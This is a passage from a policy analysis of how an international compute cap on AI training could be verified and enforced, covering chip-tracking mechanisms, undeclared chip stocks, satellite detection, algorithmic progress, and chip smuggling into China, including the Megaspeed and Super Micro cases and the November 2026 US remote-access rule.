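*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more optimistic. It concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. One of its schemes would install special-purpose verification devices in data centers and create a mutually verified data center that can check sensitive work without revealing it.

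Scher and Thiergart also expected most technical methods to need years of research. Until then, they argue, inspectors with enough access can often do the same job. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that none are removed.

Suppliers can impose a built-in mechanism on every buyer that has no other source of chips, but putting one in place takes most of a decade. Inspections could start at once, and external monitors could follow within a few years, but each host government has to agree to admit them, which is harder to secure when many countries have their own programs.

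### What the host state has to allow

Built-in mechanisms also depend to some extent on the host state, as the table shows. The table uses Ansari's ratings, in which "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What suppliers can do alone | What the host state has to allow |
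|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance needs research | Add the function to new chips and run the servers | Connections to the servers; inspections for tampering |
| Usage meters | Need research | Build them into new chips | Readings to leave the country; inspections for tampering |
| Expiring licenses | Need research | Build them into new chips and refuse renewals | Nothing, as long as the chip resists tampering |
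| Connection limits | Near-term with external equipment; speculative on the chip | Sell chips in fixed groups | Inspection of cables and network equipment |
| Training records | Need research | Supply the recording software | Access to the records and permission to repeat parts of a run |
| FlexHEG monitors | Need research | Fit them to new chips before sale | Installation on existing chips; inspections of the enclosures |

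An owner can disconnect a chip from the internet. The supplier then receives no location signals or meter readings, and cannot tell whether the owner is hiding a violation or keeping a sensitive computer offline. Expiring licenses deal with this best, because a chip that receives no renewal eventually stops working.

How much tampering a chip has to withstand depends on who owns it. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for software flaws. Better-equipped groups could attack the hardware of selected chips, and states have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. Even a state would struggle to do this thousands of times, and the violation in the earlier example takes 290,000 H100s. The more serious dangers are a flaw in every chip of the same model and a weakness that someone adds during production.

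Ansari concludes that chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The IAEA relies on the same principle in nuclear inspections. But this works only in countries that admit inspectors. Elsewhere nobody would see the evidence, so the chip itself would have to withstand a government's laboratories. Hardware protection is least reliable in countries that have not signed any agreement, which are the countries the supply-chain argument was supposed to cover.

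### The fear of an off-switch

Buyers have reason to worry about a chip that someone abroad can switch off. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fit within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

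American proposals had given China some grounds for suspicion. Before the Chip Security Act appeared, Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The act was more cautious. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and did not require kill switches. The draft deferred the question of slowing chips to a later study. These limits may not reassure a foreign buyer much, since Congress can amend the law after the buyer has installed the chips.

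An expiring license is also an off-switch, but one the buyer knows about. The buyer would mainly fear that the licensing authority might use it in an unrelated trade dispute or a war. The IAEA has no comparable power to shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative, although technically it needs only research and development.

One proposed response, recommended by Petrie and colleagues, is to build the FlexHEG processor from open-source designs that any government's engineers could examine. Each government could then pick chips at random from a delivery and cut them open to check that they match the design. But the design of the AI chip itself, which has tens of billions of transistors, would still be Nvidia's secret, and checking the FlexHEG processor would not prove that the AI chip contained no hidden switch.

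External monitors also offer some protection against this. If all data has to pass through a device that the host state helped to design, the device can block any message the agreement does not allow, including a command to shut down. It could not stop a hidden function that needed no command. The supplier states would also have to trust the device, so both sides would need to inspect it before installation and from time to time afterwards.

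Another proposal would require several governments to approve each license. Suppose five governments hold signing keys, and each would renew a law-abiding country's license with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the license is renewed only 59 percent of the time, and any one of the five can switch off the country's chips. If three are enough, it is renewed 99 percent of the time, but a country that has broken the agreement could keep its chips running with the support of any three. Sharing control would also mean that the United States could no longer decide alone what American chips do abroad. Neither the Chip Security Act nor Fleet Intelligence gives other governments any such control.

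## Chips already sold and the shrinking compute a violation needs

Suppliers can set conditions only on chips they have yet to deliver, and most chips already in data centers lack the mechanisms described above. An agreement has to bring these chips under its rules too, which gets harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough for a violation has to be monitored. Enforcing an agreement then requires keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips.

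The plan for the monitored chips assumes that inspectors have continuous access to every site and can cut a building's power as a last resort. The inspectors watch each chip individually, so the monitoring works about as well for small violations as for large ones. But the host government still has to agree to it.

Supplier concentration helps mainly with new chips, which inspectors can follow from the few plants that make them. Tracking new chips gets harder only slowly as the compute needed for a violation falls. A small theft in transit would then matter more, and a country might eventually build a secret factory for simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the small data center it supplied.

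The concentration of the supply chain helps much less with undeclared chips. A supplier's old sales records show who first bought a chip, but not where it is now. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to find the old ones only once, when the agreement began, but any they missed could contribute to a violation for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, and chips keep working after developers stop training frontier models on them.

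### How much of the stock is unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, counted as a group, and the rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

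These figures are labeled as chips but are probably H100-equivalents. *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies on the same date, which is nearly the same number. The choice of unit hardly affects the total, since Epoch AI puts both chips and H100-equivalents at roughly 20 million.

Inspectors who know a chip's owner may still not know where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the total to specific data centers, although it had looked only for large and visible ones. Its *AI Chip Owners* does not record locations and leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates separately. Epoch AI also estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million would have been in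 warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings, where electricity use could not have revealed them.

The estimates are also too rough to rule out a violation. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The world total is probably more accurate than the figure for any one chip, but the 290,000 chips in the earlier example are only 1.4 percent of that total. Governments could get better estimates from the suppliers' order books, which is another reason to want the suppliers' cooperation.

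Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million in the third quarter, Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. If the unaccounted share stayed at about 5 percent, the missing 1 million H100-equivalents would grow to 2.5 million, so each year without an agreement would leave more chips to find.

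Rapid growth also helps the suppliers. If they controlled all sales from now on and the stock kept growing at the same rate, today's chips would make up only 15 percent of the world's computing power in two years. Like refusing further supply, this would hold back a developer trying to stay in front, but not one that only wants to exceed a fixed cap.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If those two governments declared their chips honestly, inspectors could account for most of the stock. But the other 18 percent of the 50 million H100-equivalents is still 9 million, and the countries holding them include those starting national programs.

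### How small a site inspectors could find

Satellite images are the main way to find a data center without its government's help. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips themselves fit into a building of only about 2,000 square meters. According to US figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, about 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks suspicious.

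Smaller sites look much more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and needs no unusual cooling. Small sites are also hard to pick out in electricity records. By one estimate, the world has only 335 to 1,325 data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary commercial customers draw about as much power as 100 H100s.

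Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could detect most undeclared sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and far fewer of the smaller ones. They base this figure on a single open-source analysis, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are weak evidence for where the detection limit lies, and an intelligence agency could probably find smaller sites than the program can. But deliberate concealment would make sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

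Satellites detect heat, and newer chips do more computation for the same heat. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles roughly every two to three years. A 10-megawatt site filled with chips twice as efficient as the H100 would have the computing power of 20,000 H100s, but would look the same to a satellite as a 10-megawatt site filled with H100s.

### What each proposed cap would take

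On the earlier assumptions of 100 days and 40 percent of top speed, a site at the detection limit could perform

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Whether that is enough for a violation depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, whose limits for a single training run differ by a factor of a thousand. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10^25, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) set it at 10^27. The costs below use Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

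| Cap | Proposal | H100s that reach it in 100 days | Cost of the chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290 | $9 million | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | $90 million | 3 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | $9 billion | 290 MW |

Supplier control supports the highest cap, 10^27, far better than the others. Violating that cap would take 290,000 chips, so suppliers and inspectors can lose track of almost one chip in 70 from a stock of 20 million and still keep that many from a violator. The violator would also need more than a quarter of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be untraceable. Violating the lowest cap, 10^24, takes only 37 servers, which a university or medium-sized company could already own, and to prevent it suppliers and inspectors can lose track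 of only one chip in 70,000.

The 16-chip limit on unmonitored sites in Scher and colleagues' treaty would work if everyone obeyed it, because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But satellites probably cannot find a group of 290 H100s, so Scher and colleagues would rely on police, intelligence agencies, informants and inspections. All of these except foreign spying depend on each country's own government. Enforcing a cap this low therefore requires the consent of all the other countries, not just the supplier states.

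The two proposals with the highest cap would also require a license for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Because 2,900 chips are enough for a run of that size, supplier control could enforce their ban much better than their licensing system. *A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about 10,000 H100s at full speed and close to the size that satellites can detect. At 40 percent of that speed, a developer would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

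### Better algorithms

A compute cap is meant to keep models below a level of ability that governments consider dangerous. As algorithms improve, developers can reach that level with less compute, so governments have to lower the cap for it to remain effective. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

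At that rate, an ability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take 3.5 × 10^25 in a little over three years, and a site with 10,000 H100s could then reach it. This could happen in as little as two years or take almost six. A government that began with an enforceable cap would therefore have to lower it within a few years to a level where inspectors could no longer find all the violators.

A later example fits this estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the model's size and training data. That is around a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and was clearly weaker. A sixfold reduction in 21 months means the compute needed halved about every eight months. This is only one case, though,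 and DeepSeek was unusually good at saving compute.

A small violator may gain less from such progress than a large developer would. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements separately in small models. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period. Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. If later improvements also work best at large scale, a developer with a few hundred chips would benefit less than the eight-month figure suggests. The finding is more reassuring about the lowest cap than about the highest, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips would not be operating at such a small scale.

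Both studies stop at 2023, and progress may have sped up since. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored above the recent trend on Epoch AI's index of general ability. They say AI's growing role in AI research could speed up progress, but call the score one data point. The index also doesn't distinguish gains due to better algorithms from gains due to larger training runs.

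Scher and colleagues would slow this progress by restricting the research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Chip suppliers can do almost nothing to help, because a researcher can test many ideas on a small cluster, and a country outside the agreement can let its researchers publish what they find.

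### Better chips and scattered sites

A training run takes the same number of operations on better chips, but it needs fewer chips. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a leading AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Combined with algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed every eight months, this would cut the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Supplier control helps here because a violator can get the newer chips only from the suppliers, while one that has to rely on hidden old chips gains only from the better algorithms.

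H100-equivalents also understate what newer chips can do when they run a finished model. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for running AI agents. The GB300's advantage in raw operations is much smaller. In a test on a real model, it achieved about half the calculated rate. A limit measured only in operations would miss much of this gain, which matters if the danger comes from running many copies of a model.

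A developer can also divide a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and they expect violators to try this because an agreement would make large sites risky. The runs that developers have spread over the internet so far are small. INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, was trained on a trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a later run with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times as much and almost half of Scher and colleagues' cap, but only about a two-thousandth of 10^27.

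Scattering chips across many sites is a poor way to break a high cap, because each extra site adds a chance of discovery. It is technically possible, since volunteers trained *Covenant-72B* over ordinary internet connections and a government could lay much faster cables between its sites. But a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 30 sites, each with just under 10,000 H100s. If each site had a 10 percent chance of being discovered, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 stayed secret would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. To break a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a violator would need only one such site.

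### Starting from someone else's model

These figures are for training a model from scratch. A violator can avoid most of that work by starting from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to download. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. It did this without human help, for about $1,000 each. Building such attacks previously took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The attacks required no new training run, so no training cap would have applied.

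Further training can add new abilities to a model with a fraction of the computing power used to build it. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, with about 147,000 hours of chip time, according to figures the company published in *Nature* in 2025. This was 5 percent of the chip time that V3 had taken, and 61 chips could supply it in 100 days. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on mathematics and programming. Scher and colleagues address this route with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on the further training of existing models. If R1's chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, its training used about twice this limit. A violator could exceed the limit with 29 H100s in 100 days.

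Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can take even less compute. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers written by a Google model, and used them to train an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, the training took about 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest proposed cap.

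Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model, though, and Google had trained the one that wrote the answers. Distillation takes little compute because other developers have already done the compute-intensive training, and it seldom makes a model much better than its teacher. An agreement that stopped larger training runs everywhere would therefore also stop the supply of better teachers. But it could not recall weights that were already public, so governments that want a cap to prevent a particular ability have to agree on the cap before anyone releases an open model that has that ability or could easily acquire it.

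The number of national programs matters because each one that publishes a strong model reduces the compute all the others need, including those that suppliers have cut off. Suppliers could restrict publication as a condition of sale, but they would have to detect and punish a breach after the model was already public. A government that wants to avoid dependence on American and Chinese companies may also see open publication as a good way to win users.

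### Does the frontier still need large clusters?

Defenders of chip control can reply that these shortcuts lead only to models behind the frontier, and that advancing the frontier still takes enormous clusters. The size of current training runs supports this argument. Epoch AI puts the largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions used here, that takes 145,000 H100s for 100 days. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need four years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

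The gap between a hidden site and the largest open one is also widening. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and its data show the capacity of the largest data center doubling every seven months. A recent record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips. Even China struggles to keep up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

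But a cap would stop this growth for everyone who obeyed it. New Carlisle alone could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 41 days, so even the highest proposed cap would already restrict the leading developers. Once they stopped at the cap, a violator could use better algorithms to catch up with them, because their training compute would no longer be growing.

How much protection chip control gives therefore depends on what governments mainly want to prevent. A sudden leap beyond the best existing models would take so many chips that suppliers could probably stop a newcomer for several years. But keeping other developers a few years behind helps little if the goal is to keep a fixed ability, such as breaking into widely used software, away from everyone who might misuse it. GLM 5.3, for example, broke into Firefox when it was well behind the frontier.

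## Smuggling and rented access abroad

Even if a supplier state controls every new sale, some computing power will reach users it wants to exclude. China provides the best evidence of how much, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022 and Chinese companies have had strong reasons to get them anyway.

### Three ways around a sales rule

The simplest way is diversion. A company in Malaysia might order servers for its own data center and then ship them to China. This breaks American export law, which requires a license to send an advanced AI chip to China even from a third country, but it doesn't break Chinese law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise them online.

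A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and use them abroad. Since November 17, 2023, this has required an American license if the ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Purchases made with a license or before the requirement began are lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the requirement in May 2026. Quartz (2026) explains that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get high-end processors.

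The third way is for a customer in China to rent chips over the internet from a cloud company that keeps them in its own country, such as Singapore. Until November 2026, American rules generally permitted this as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for certain forbidden purposes. The cloud company exported no chips to its customer, so export law mostly did not apply.

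The supplier state keeps the most control over rented chips, because the cloud company can cut off a customer at once and has to obey the state's rules if it wants more chips. A subsidiary's chips are harder to take back, but they are in a country whose government might admit inspectors. Diverted chips are in a country that won't help recover them, and they can keep working for years.

### How many chips reached China

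Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods and excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

One method counts chips leaving the lawful supply chain. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scales it up to include undiscovered smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of the total, most likely about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the reported H100-equivalents reached China, the total would range from 250,000 at a detection rate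 of 80 percent to 2 million at 10 percent.

The other method estimates the number of chips on sale inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each handles. It follows earlier work by Grunewald and Fist for CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. These figures implied that roughly 100,000 H100s were in stock in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can exaggerate their stock, and more than one can advertise the same chips.

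The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares Epoch AI's combined figures with earlier ones from CNAS and from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is the middle of a range.

| H100-equivalents smuggled into China | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
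| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from the same source. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Super Micro case described below. Trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and these cover only one route, but they make a total in the hundreds of thousands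 more plausible.

Smuggled chips therefore made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and would be the majority at the top of Epoch AI's range. They made up only about 3 percent of the world's total, slightly less than the capacity of one Amazon data center at New Carlisle.

For a compute cap, it matters more that even the low end of Epoch AI's range reaches 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A developer with all 660,000 in the central estimate could finish the run in about 44 days, though as far as anyone knows, no single developer has that many. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and collecting 290,000 chips would take more than a thousand such orders. But a government that wanted a large cluster could buy from many dealers or requisition chips from companies that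 already had them.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the diverted or missing chips on Epoch AI's list, and no court has decided either. Only one case on the list has a chip count supported by a plea deal. It involved a company called Hao Global and 1,776 H100s, less than 1 percent of the total.

In the larger of the two cases by computing power, the US government has indicted several employees of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and arrested a company executive. The indictment, as Epoch AI describes it, alleges that they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that could not use so many and sent most of them to China through brokers. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment gives specifics for only $510 million of servers reaching China, all in April and May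 2025. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, has faced investigations but no announced charges. Reports put its deals for Nvidia chips at $12 billion (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), and company records that Reuters later reviewed show $13.3 billion (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, 2026). Neither figure shows how many chips were delivered or where they went. A count that Epoch AI quotes from Bloomberg is more useful. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's range for how many of the missing 50,000 reached China starts at zero.

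The same records include $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba. The deposits are consistent with a plan to rent computing power to Alibaba, which could have been lawful at the time, but they don't prove that such a plan existed. A supplier could not have told from Megaspeed's orders alone whether Megaspeed was buying chips to rent out or to divert.

According to a timeline published by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Commerce agents inspected the company with Singapore's police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore has had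 its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases. Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025.

Accounts differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The official timeline and Nvidia both give June 2025, but Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he ordered the block in October, according to the Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply its customers in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found another $787 million of imports by Megaspeed after the cutoff. At the Super Micro price, that would buy about 44,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a training run of 10^26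 FLOP in 100 days.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions about this under oath on December 1, 2026. He had resigned in November over an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), and Nvidia has since reinstated him. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a prepared statement in which he denied that Nvidia had broken export law or sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

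In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In a later interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to the committee majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, described a stronger concession, saying Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Huang did not admit in either account that Nvidia or Megaspeed had done anything illegal. According to the majority, he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company.

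Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies can handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify his chip sales to China and asked why the government had allowed them.

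### One seller to watch

Advocates of chip control see a dominant seller as an advantage, and the Megaspeed case partly supports them. Investigators could get most of what they needed on Megaspeed's purchases from one company, and Nvidia's own count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites revealed the gap of 50,000. With twenty sellers of similar size, somebody would have had to combine twenty sets of records to notice the gap.

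But anyone who relied on Nvidia to refuse suspicious customers also relied on its judgment of what was suspicious. Nvidia supplies about three fifths of the world's AI computing power, so a lax standard there would affect most of the market. Teter told the committee that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty Blackwell chips are roughly 110 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. A violator could collect 290,000 H100-equivalents this way only if about 2,600 customers each lost 50 chips, but three such customers would be enough for the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP.

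Nvidia also has an interest in selling. Jensen Huang told the committees that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). His relationship with Alice Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia's customer Megaspeed, added a conflict of interest. In 2025 Teter learned that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met her and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singapore investigation. He then asked BIS officials about the American investigation, and they replied that sharing information about an ongoing case would be "highly unusual". When asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". This account comes from the majority's summary, and the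 majority's chairman is one of Jensen Huang's sharpest critics.

If Nvidia was slow to stop selling to Megaspeed, a simple explanation is that nobody at Nvidia had much reason to look closely. Its main defense is that it did not know of any diversion, and many export rules apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of where a product is going. American law counts deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but that is much harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a memo. A lack of other buyers can't explain a delay, because demand for Nvidia's AI chips far exceeded supply in 2025 and Nvidia could easily have sold Megaspeed's share to somebody else.

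The government could have acted without waiting for Nvidia by sending it an "is informed" letter, in which BIS formally tells a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and blocked the company voluntarily. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024, so it was responsible for at least part of the delay. Meeks has asked why the administration didn't tell Nvidia about its concerns, and Scott has demanded a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Gioino reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

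Such failures would matter more under an international agreement, because other governments would be relying on the compliance department of a company they can't inspect and on an American bureau that might not share its suspicions. A registry like Belfield's would reduce this dependence if server makers and cloud companies reported to it too.

### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule published on November 16 and in effect since November 19, closes most of the gap for rented chips. A company now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are for a data center anywhere abroad that will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or an embargoed country. A company is from such a country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

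A data center also needs the license if it changes its customers later. An operator in Thailand that bought chips to serve local banks would need a license before renting a large number of them to a Chinese AI company. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or posts to show users, are exempt.

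"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At 40 percent of top speed, as assumed earlier, 750 H100s need about 39 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP, just over a year for 10^25 and about a century for 10^27. A customer could therefore comply with the rule and still violate the lowest proposed cap, but not the highest. The threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their work as a unit. If a customer rented 700 chips at each of several sites and connected them for one training run, BIS would probably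 regard the sites as linked.

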